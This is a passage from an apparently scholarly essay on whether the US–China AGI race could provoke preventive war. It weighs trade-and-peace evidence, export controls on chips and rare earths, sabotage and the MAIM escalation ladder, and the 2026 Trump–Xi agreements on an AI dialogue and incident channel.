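Trade also gives some people at home something to lose from a war, and they will oppose it. In 2025, when China stopped buying American soybeans during a tariff dispute, farmers pressed the Trump administration for a deal. In *Trade and War, Revisited*, Ito (2025) argues that this pressure works mainly in democracies, where voters can remove a government that ignores them. The Chinese Communist Party cannot be voted out, though it does worry about unemployment and unrest.

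Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, doubt that the fear of lost trade prevents many conflicts. If a war would hurt one state badly, its rival can demand more, and the two may end up as close to fighting as before. Gartzke and his coauthors think economic ties help mainly by letting governments show resolve without using force. A government can show that it isn't bluffing by imposing sanctions that hurt its own companies, or by letting frightened investors leave.

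In October 2025, China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, and President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later, the two governments agreed to suspend their newest measures for a year. Each had learned something about how much harm the other would risk, without either using military force.

But this kind of signal helps most when states might fight because they misjudge each other's resolve, and it does little to solve the commitment problem. A rare-earth embargo could convince Washington that China was serious about stopping an American AGI project, but it would not make China more likely to believe an American promise of future restraint.

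### What the statistics show

*Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001) examined nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. It counted disputes in which at least one member of the armed forces died, and measured each pair's trade as a share of GDP in the state that depended on it less. For a typical pair of neighbours, the chance of a fatal dispute beginning in a given year was 0.86 percent if they traded little and 0.58 percent, about a third lower, if their trade was higher than that of nine in ten neighbouring pairs.

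Peace also encourages trade, so a correlation between them doesn't show that trade causes peace. Oneal and Russett therefore controlled for each pair of countries' disputes over the previous seven years, and found that past trade still helped to predict disputes. They also found that a fatal dispute cut a pair's trade by a third in the following year. Their method cannot completely rule out a hidden cause of both trade and peace, such as a slow improvement in political relations.

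An earlier study, Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996), used data from 1870 to 1938 that included 270 military disputes and 14 wars. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) summarises its findings: low to moderate interdependence may go with fewer conflicts, but high interdependence can go with more.

In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke looked beyond trade to free markets more generally. Using data from 1950 to 1992, he found that open capital markets, economic development and similar foreign policy interests accounted for much of the peace that other scholars had credited to democracy. If he is right, China's lack of elections matters less than Ito suggests. But China restricts the flow of money across its borders, and its foreign policy interests differ sharply from America's.

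The best recent attempt to separate cause from effect is *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from 1962 to 2014, when better aircraft made it much cheaper to send goods by air. This helped some pairs of countries far more than others because of geography, not politics. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is 14,000 kilometres, while the direct air route is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so air freight changed little for them. According to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the study's authors co-wrote, a doubling of trade caused by cheaper air freight reduced the probability of military conflict by roughly 30 percent. Trade also made governments less likely to regard each other as threatening rivals.

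Ito's results give reason to doubt that this average applies to the United States and China. In data from 1976 to 2014, Ito found that trade was associated with peace between democracies, but that the link was weak or almost absent if one of the two states was authoritarian. Even between democracies, doubling trade lowered the yearly risk of a dispute by only about 0.05 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the average risk. Ito also tried to reproduce an influential 2008 study that had used tariff preferences for poor countries to isolate the effect of trade. The study's code had scored some pairs of countries 5 or 8 on a scale with a maximum of 2, and once Ito corrected the error, the method no longer worked.

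Feng and colleagues handle cause and effect better, while Ito looks more closely at the kind of country pair that matters here. The two results are hard to reconcile because CSIS lists China among the countries where trade most reduced the risk of conflict. For the United States and China, a fair estimate of the effect seems to be between zero and 30 percent.

That range makes the recent fall in American trade with China look undesirable but not disastrous. In 2025 American goods exports to China fell by $36.9 billion to $106.3 billion, and imports from China fell by $130.4 billion to $308.4 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December and Annual 2025* (2026). Total goods trade fell by 29 percent. If the 30 percent estimate also worked in reverse, this would raise the risk of conflict by about 19 percent, for example from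 1 in 1,000 per year to 1.2 in 1,000. The remaining trade still equaled 1.3 to 1.4 percent of American GDP, slightly above the level that Oneal and Russett used for a highly interdependent pair.

These figures come mostly from small clashes between ordinary states, so they are weak evidence about whether a superpower would give up trade to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

### What each country would lose

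The price of some goods greatly understates their importance. China imported about $385 billion of chips in 2024, more than it spent on crude oil, although it re-exported many of them in phones and computers. It also depends on foreign chipmaking tools. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has never delivered one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that had not yet made a working chip.

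The United States depends on China for rare earths. VoxTalks Economics' *The Safety Paradox* describes a Chinese near-monopoly across mining, refining and magnet production. China's position is strongest in the later stages. In 2024 it accounted for about 60 percent of mining, 91 percent of refining and 94 percent of magnet production, according to the International Energy Agency. It supplied about 70 percent of American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals from 2020 to 2023, according to the US Geological Survey. An F-35 fighter contains more than 400 kilograms of rare earths, so in a long war the United States would need supplies from its enemy to replace its losses.

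Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of its annual output. In the first year, China's economy would shrink by almost 17 percent and America's by almost 7 percent. Much of the damage would come from the loss of Taiwanese chips, so a war that spared Taiwan's factories might cost less. A Chinese leader who had promised prosperity would still find such losses hard to explain.

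### Angell and the trade of 1914

European leaders went to war in 1914 even though they faced enormous economic losses. Britain was Germany's largest export market. The heads of Lloyd's of London had told a government committee that Lloyd's would pay the claims if the Royal Navy sank German ships insured there.

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British writer Norman Angell argued that war had become futile, although people often cite him as saying that trade had made it impossible. He reasoned that modern wealth rested on credit and commerce, so a conqueror could not carry it off, and even the winner would be poorer. Angell wrote the book because he feared that governments didn't understand this and might fight. They did fight in 1914, even though he was right about the cost.

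Defenders of the theory that trade brings peace can point out that the 1914 crisis began between countries with weaker trade ties. Austria-Hungary closed its border to Serbian livestock in 1906 and Serbia found other customers, so each had less to lose from fighting the other. The countries with more to lose then joined in, partly because of alliances and partly because German generals feared Russia's growing army more than they feared lost exports.

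More recently, trade failed to prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia sold Europe a large share of its gas and risked losing its best customer. But Russian leaders may have expected Europe's need for gas to keep its response mild. Dependence can restrain the country that would have to punish an attack as well as the country considering one.

### A state that expects to be cut off

The strongest objection to relying on trade to prevent war comes from Dale Copeland, whose theory of declining powers was discussed earlier. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, his *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) argues that the effect of trade depends on how states expect it to develop, so the same volume of trade can support peace in one decade and lead to war in the next. A state that expects good trade for years has much to lose from war. A state that depends on imports and expects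 a rival to cut them off will expect to decline if it stays at peace, and it may decide to fight while it still has supplies.

According to a review in Responsible Statecraft, Copeland found that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong causal role in 30 of 40 historical periods. Like Allison's count, this one depends on one scholar's reading of the documents. It also includes periods in which trade helped keep the peace, so it doesn't measure how often war broke out.

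Japan in 1941 is the best-known example. The United States supplied about four-fifths of its oil. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, which in practice stopped the oil shipments. Japan had enough oil stored for perhaps two years, and less if it fought. Its leaders could satisfy the Americans by withdrawing from China, where they had been at war since 1937, or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. They chose the oilfields, and attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering.

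Japan's leaders knew that the United States was far stronger. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) discusses why a weaker state might still start a war for economic reasons. One explanation is that it expects its position to get even worse. This is the logic of preventive war, and in Japan's case the embargo was causing the decline.

Oneal and Russett tested Copeland's idea and found no support for it. They compared three hypothetical pairs of states that all ended with the same high level of trade. The yearly risk of a fatal dispute was 0.58 percent if trade had been steady, 0.61 percent if it had risen and 0.55 percent if it had fallen. But this is a poor test of what happened to Japan. The pair with falling trade started at twice the final level, so it traded more than the others over the seven years and was still trading heavily at the end. We can also learn little from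 a smooth decline about how leaders react when a supplier suddenly cuts off their oil.

### Chips, rare earths and the new embargoes

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Copeland's theory suggests that this is dangerous, because it gives Chinese leaders reason to think that the gap in AI may widen however well they behave. The American rules on overseas data centres that were delaying Chinese models in late November 2026 give them similar reason to think so.

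China has used its leverage in return. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Within weeks Ford had to stop production at a Chicago factory for lack of magnets. Each country now knows the other can hurt it, and both are trying to become less vulnerable. In 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, while China has invested heavily in chip-making tools.

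So far China has responded to four years of chip controls with stockpiles, smuggling, domestic production and restrictions of its own, which is decent evidence against the idea that an embargo soon leads to war. One reason may be that a navy stops without fuel, while a data centre without new chips keeps working for years, even as its owner falls behind. Japan, facing an oil embargo in 1941, could seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. China can't secure chips the same way, because the Taiwanese factories that make most of the world's advanced chips need foreign tools, software and materials to keep running.

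The controls could still create the kind of decline that leads to preventive war if AGI turned out to depend on enormous numbers of new chips. A Chinese government that believed this would see a widening gap that American policy was designed to maintain. The danger would be greatest if the controls seemed permanent, whatever China conceded. Japan was at least offered terms, although its leaders considered them unbearable.

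There is also an argument for restricting some kinds of trade. *Microchips and sneakers* distinguishes trade in strategic goods from ordinary trade, and concludes that the peaceful effect of trade can fade as the weaker state gets better at turning its gains into power. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, Liu and Wen (2021) model two states that bargain while globalisation shifts power between them, and find that some trade barriers can keep the peace by making a preventive trade war less rewarding. Their model is about tariffs, not military force, but the reasoning partly carries over. An American president who let China buy every chip it wanted might become more afraid of Chinese AI, and so more tempted to use force against it. Export controls reduce that fear, but they also make China more afraid of being excluded.

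### What AI adds

An attack on the chip supply would harm the attacker's own AI programme if it relied on the same factories as its rival. This gives the United States a strong reason to avoid a war around Taiwan, from which it imported $201.4 billion of goods in 2025, $85.2 billion more than in 2024. China would lose less if the factories stopped, because export controls already keep it from buying many of the best chips. Selling China some advanced chips, as the Trump administration has done, gives it a stake in keeping the factories running.

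Shared supply chains protect chip factories better than they protect laboratories. China could damage an American data centre without reducing its own supply of chips. But Chinese developers learn from the output of American models, so crippling an American laboratory would leave them with less to copy.

Advanced automation could make trade less of a restraint on war. Much of the trade between the United States and China exists because Chinese factories make things more cheaply than American ones. If AI and robots made production cheap everywhere, the United States would need fewer Chinese goods and China could replace more foreign machinery. Automation would not change where minerals are found, though better chemistry might provide substitutes for some of them. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that rapid growth from AGI could largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict.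 However, that abundance might also make war less expensive.

The first state with AGI would probably also be the first to become self-sufficient, so trade would restrain it least when it might be tempted to attack a rival that was catching up. This slightly strengthens the worry that a state with a monopoly on AGI is the more likely attacker. Before AGI arrives, the two countries still need each other, and trade gives the state that is behind another reason not to risk war.

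### How much trade adds to nuclear deterrence

Even a loss of 17 percent of GDP is small compared with the damage from a nuclear war, so trade adds very little to the reasons the United States and China already have to avoid general war.

Trade could matter more for a limited strike. In the earlier example, an attack averts an expected loss of 6 for the calm leader. Suppose a small strike carries only a 3 percent chance of nuclear war, which adds an expected loss of 3, and direct losses of 2. The total is 5, so the strike is just worthwhile. If the victim would also cut off trade worth 5 to the attacker, the loss rises to 10 and the strike no longer makes sense. A threat to stop selling magnets is also much easier to believe than a threat to use nuclear weapons over a damaged data centre.

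The attacker might expect the embargo to be short, though. Oneal and Russett found that an isolated dispute affected trade for only a year or two, as businesses went back to their old customers. Trade also does little to prevent covert sabotage, since a victim that cannot identify the culprit doesn't know whose trade to cut off.

Poor relations between the United States and China have already damaged much of the trade that is supposed to restrain them. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) estimates that worsening political relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk worldwide, half of it between these two countries. A further fall in their trade would weaken the argument that trade discourages war, especially if each country found other suppliers for the goods it cannot do without. American imports from Vietnam rose by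 $57.3 billion in 2025, but many Vietnamese factories use Chinese parts, so American dependence on China has fallen less than official figures indicate.

A slow economic separation would mostly remove a modest restraint on war. A sudden and complete embargo would be worse, because it would remove that restraint while the target was still dependent on imports and could estimate when its supplies would run out. If China made its own chip-making tools and the United States made its own magnets, each would fear an embargo less but would also have less to lose by fighting the other.

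## Would rivals choose means short of war?

A government that fears losing the AI race can spend more on its own models, steal or sabotage its rival's, hire the rival's researchers, cut off the rival's supply of chips, or bargain for limits on both countries. Any of these would harm it far less than a war between nuclear powers. Sceptics conclude that even a badly frightened government would try these methods first and consider war only if they failed.

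The Soviet Union did much of this after 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Stalin poured resources into a crash programme, brought in German scientists and used designs that Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on from the American laboratory at Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American one, and historians usually credit the spies with saving a year or two. But the Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people and was too weak to attack the United States. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a state can catch up without a war than that a state able to attack would choose not to.

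### Comparing the options

The table gives rough judgements for a state that is behind in AI.

| Option | Cost to the state | Likely effect on the gap | Deniability | Risk of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race harder | Very high, but it buys useful technology | Narrows it, unless the rival speeds up too | Does not apply | Low |
| Steal models or research | Low | Could remove months of it | Good until someone is caught | Low, mostly criminal charges and sanctions |
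| Copy published models | Low | Keeps it to months | Partial | Low, mostly tighter access |
| Hire the rival's researchers | Moderate | Narrows it slowly | Does not apply | Low, mostly travel restrictions |
| Restrict exports | Lost sales | Delays the rival until it finds substitutes | None | High, but economic |
| Covert sabotage | Low | Delays the rival by weeks or months, if it works | Good at first, worse with repetition | Moderate |
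| Negotiate limits | Inspections and slower progress | Could freeze it | Does not apply | Low |
| Bomb data centres | High | Delays the rival by months or a few years | None | Very high |

Theft, copying and hiring help the follower without slowing the leader. They may satisfy a government that wants to keep up, but not one that expects the leader to lose control of AGI. Such a government has to slow its rival, by agreement or by force.

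A state that already has a monopoly on AGI has fewer alternatives to war, because it has no need to steal the technology. It can still guard its secrets, restrict exports, sabotage its rival or offer a bargain. The argument that states would choose other means over war is therefore weaker for an attack to preserve a monopoly, the kind of attack Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely.

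Hiring scientists is slow but can matter a great deal. In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech, of being a communist and took away his security clearance. Five years later they let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

### Following fast

Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues describes a fast-follower strategy, which would suit Chinese leaders who expected China to be better than the United States at applying AGI. The United States would pay for the failed approaches, and China would use the successful ones in its factories and armed forces.

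An attack would damage the laboratories that China was learning from, and would probably also end the access that lets China follow their work. After a serious attack, the US government would hunt for spies, put the laboratories under military security and stop foreigners from using American models. China would then have to follow a wartime programme, which is much harder than following competing companies that sell their products to almost anyone.

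Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. But China would also need computing power to run the model, and Delaney warns that its shortage might keep it from competing even with identical models. Kahl estimates that American companies have about seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If AGI amounts to a workforce whose size depends on computing power, China could run about one AI worker with a stolen copy for every seven American ones.

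Fast following is a good reason for China not to attack as long as a model is mainly a product to imitate. The reason is weaker if the outcome depends on how many copies of a model a country can run, or if American companies don't release their best models and guard them well.

### MAIM's ladder of measures

Under MAIM, states also use means short of war, but they do so to stop the leader. These measures form an escalation ladder, starting with espionage to learn what a rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage that makes a project fail or perform badly, then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then missile strikes on the same targets. At the top, a state attacks many data centres or threatens things unrelated to AI. Supporters hope that a clear ladder will let both sides recognise a limited attack as limited.

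The escalation ladder puts model theft on the same rung as covert sabotage. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, says theft is arguably a kind of attack because it shrinks the thief's disadvantage. Sceptics of preventive war would count theft as a peaceful alternative. How the victim sees the theft matters more than the label, and victims of theft have rarely gone to war.

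Wildeford and Delaney argue that mutual sabotage probably won't work. They point to the lack of a clear red line, and they doubt that a victim could always tell who had attacked it, since an AI could imitate another country's coding style. They also doubt that sabotage would achieve enough because, unlike a nuclear strike, it can be undone. The victim can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

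Critics' best objection is that the victim can deter sabotage. Washington has said it might answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than run that risk. Governments also regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and that would have to change before threats of such an attack became believable.

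Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. A saboteur disables a project before it becomes dangerous, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, rather than responding to an attack. Sabotage can also succeed without anyone knowing who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change too, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

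Sabotage can delay a project anonymously. But its proponents also want early attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and an attack can't do that if the victim mistakes it for a software bug. The saboteur therefore has to give up some deniability. A frightened laboratory could also make the opposite mistake and blame China for its own error, because large training runs often fail without sabotage.

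### If sabotage fails to stop the leader

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raised an early objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses roughly what sabotage would have destroyed, so it may as well continue the programme and hope to keep it.

Some invented figures show how far this goes. Suppose success would be worth 100 to the leader and the project costs 20. If *p* is the chance that sabotage ruins it, continuing is worthwhile as long as

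(1 − *p*) × 100 > 20,

which holds until *p* reaches 80 percent. If every successful attack also did 30 in other damage, the leader would give up at about 62 percent. Sabotage would therefore have to be very reliable to deter a determined state, or hurt it in ways that went well beyond the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even against a state that keeps racing. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. If it protected its project and refused all talks, its rivals would know what it intended and could consider "sober next steps". That phrase is vague about what the rivals would actually do, which is the most important part. Once sabotage has failed against a well-protected project, little is left on the escalation ladder except missile strikes.

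The leading country might instead accept the delay, or the two governments might negotiate. Delaney expects China to start with less escalatory measures, which would leave time for a settlement, and suggests that American leaders could save face by saying they had slowed down out of concern for safety.

Iran's experience includes all of these outcomes. After the Stuxnet worm, assassins widely believed to be working for Israel killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Iran didn't go to war over these attacks, and in 2015 it agreed to limit its programme. The United States left that agreement in 2018. Explosions damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2020 and again in April 2021. Within days of the second explosion, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, closer to weapons grade than before. Israel and the United States openly bombed the programme in 2025.

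Sabotage and diplomacy took the place of an open attack on Iran's nuclear programme for about fifteen years, which supports the sceptics' view that rivals would choose means short of war. But they did not remove the motive to attack, and some of the sabotage led Iran to speed up its programme. Fifteen years might be long enough for the AI race to change, but saboteurs may not have that long in a race that moves in months.

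### How small attacks could lead to a war

These lesser measures could also lead to war even if no leader decided that a rival's AGI was worth fighting over. A government might accept a 1 percent risk of open conflict each time it sabotaged a rival, but fifty such acts would carry a combined risk of about 40 percent. Mueller points out that a small war can turn into a big one and can itself grow out of something smaller. He advises governments not to attack a serious adversary in secret unless they are ready for the consequences of being discovered.

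Sceptics can answer that great powers have put up with espionage and cyberattacks for decades. Hacking disputes between the United States and China, for example, have not led to fighting. In 2015 the United States found that hackers had taken the personal records of more than 21 million people from the government's personnel office, and officials linked the hackers to China. That September the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither country would steal trade secrets by hacking. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had kept access to some of the country's infrastructure networks for at least five years. In 2025 China accused the United States of hacking the centre that keeps its national time.

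The record is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous level of risk. If states had carried out 300 serious operations without a war, we could be 95 percent confident only that the risk of war was below about 1 percent per operation. At 1 percent each, fifty attacks would carry about a 40 percent chance of war. Most past operations also stole information and left the victim's systems running. A great power would experience a campaign to wreck what it considered the key to its future differently.

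A crisis over Taiwan would make all of this worse. Hackers need hidden access to a data centre whether they plan to steal from it or sabotage it, so a defender who finds them may not be able to tell which they intended. In calm times the defender would probably remove them and complain, but during a blockade the same discovery could look like preparation for war. Mueller also notes that in a war over Taiwan either country might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions.

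An attack on a rival's AI program during a crisis is probably the most likely way for the AI race to lead to a great war, because it depends least on what anyone believes about AGI. The crisis would already have raised the risk of nuclear war, so the attack would seem to add less to that risk than it would in peacetime.

### Proposals for lowering the pressure

Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into protection, punishment and reassurance. Protection means hiding and hardening AI facilities, spreading them out (perhaps among allies), and being able to rebuild them quickly. It works whether or not the attacker believes its target's threats and promises.

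Deterrence by punishment is harder to get right. A state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry if its rival's were damaged too, which Mueller compares to giving up a rook for a queen. A threat to retaliate in kind may therefore fail to deter it, so the defender has to threaten something worse, which is less credible. The defender could make escalation look more likely by putting possible targets near civilians, but MAIM's supporters want data centres in remote places to make escalation less likely.

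Reassurance tries to make peace more attractive. It could include technology exchanges, openness about American intentions, or a joint project with American allies. Those allies might reassure China by restraining the United States, even if China didn't take part. Mueller expects rewards to work best when they continue only while the other side behaves well. He also warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals believe actions over words.

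These approaches can undermine one another, because a state cannot protect its laboratories as well as possible and also reassure rivals by leaving those laboratories easy to attack. A few measures avoid this problem. For instance, the ability to trace secret attacks makes punishment more credible without threatening anyone who isn't planning such an attack.

Mazarr's plan in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would replace MAIM's threats of sabotage with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. Each country would also learn as much as possible about the other's programme, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its whole society for AI-driven attacks and accidents. Mazarr is counting on AI to progress gradually, in which case the main dangers to both countries would be more like a series of emergencies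 than a sudden defeat. However, the spying the plan requires could easily look like preparation for the sabotage it forbids.

To make American restraint believable, Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, or changing who in government may use the most powerful systems and how they may use them. Since an aggressive government could make the same promises as a peaceful one, they also look for "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make the feared attack very difficult or impossible. They accept that if a rival were certain of American dominance, reassuring it might take technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy work.

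Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy requires less trust. The United States would make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as those forces changed. It would not try to win the AGI race or slow it.

If the sceptics are wrong about what leaders believe, resilience and restraint would work much better together than separately. For example, suppose a leader puts the chance of ruin by a rival's AGI at 51 percent and thinks an attack would remove 80 percent of the threat. As in the earlier scoring, ruin counts as a loss of 100 and an attack causes an expected loss of 12.

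| What the rival does | Chance of ruin | Share of the threat an attack removes | Expected loss averted | Does the leader attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 80% | 41 | Yes |
| Shows restraint, halving the chance that it would use its advantage | 26% | 80% | 20 | Yes |
| Becomes resilient | 51% | 30% | 15 | Yes |
| Does both | 26% | 30% | 8 | No |

If the leader were 90 percent sure of ruin, resilience would have to make an attack less than about 13 percent effective, which no country could count on. Promises wouldn't help much either, because the leader would no longer believe them. The remaining option is a limit on the AI itself that both countries can check. Nobody yet knows how to check such a limit well, so it would be a mistake to put off that work until leaders were that frightened.

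### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that it had produced no formal agreement on AI. Hours later, each government published its own list of results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, matches the American wording on both points, except that it calls the technology AI.

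These are the firmest commitments of the year because both governments put them in writing, but they contain little detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the alert channel or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November and planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models.

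Accounts of the results of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen rely more on what officials said afterwards. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026), but this is broader and vaguer than what Bessent described. By late November neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans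 in charge of military AI*).

Human control would reduce the risk that automated weapons start a war by mistake, but it does little to stop people from deliberately choosing preventive war. The incident channel is more relevant because it would let each government ask the other about a collapsed training run or an escaped model before assuming the worst. The answer might be a lie, but checking it would take time and so delay a decision to retaliate.

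A communication channel between rivals is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Signs that the alternatives are failing

A turn to sabotage by hackers would be one of the clearest warnings. A state that expects to catch up wants its rival's laboratories to keep running so it can keep copying them. If Chinese hackers who had been copying files began damaging systems instead, it would suggest that Beijing no longer expected to catch up. American sabotage of Chinese projects, after years of relying on export controls, would suggest that Washington no longer trusted the controls to preserve its lead.

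The victim's response would matter as much. Governments have usually responded to hacking with sanctions, criminal charges and hacking of their own. If a government responded to sabotage of an AI project with physical destruction, the long record of restraint would be much less useful for predicting what came next.

Diplomacy could fail less visibly if the two governments stopped holding the dialogue, or kept meeting without ever settling which incidents to report. It would be more serious if a laboratory had a major failure, its government suspected sabotage, and neither side used the channel. The worst case would be a follower that was still falling further behind after trying theft, sabotage and negotiation, and whose leaders were telling one another that only force was left.
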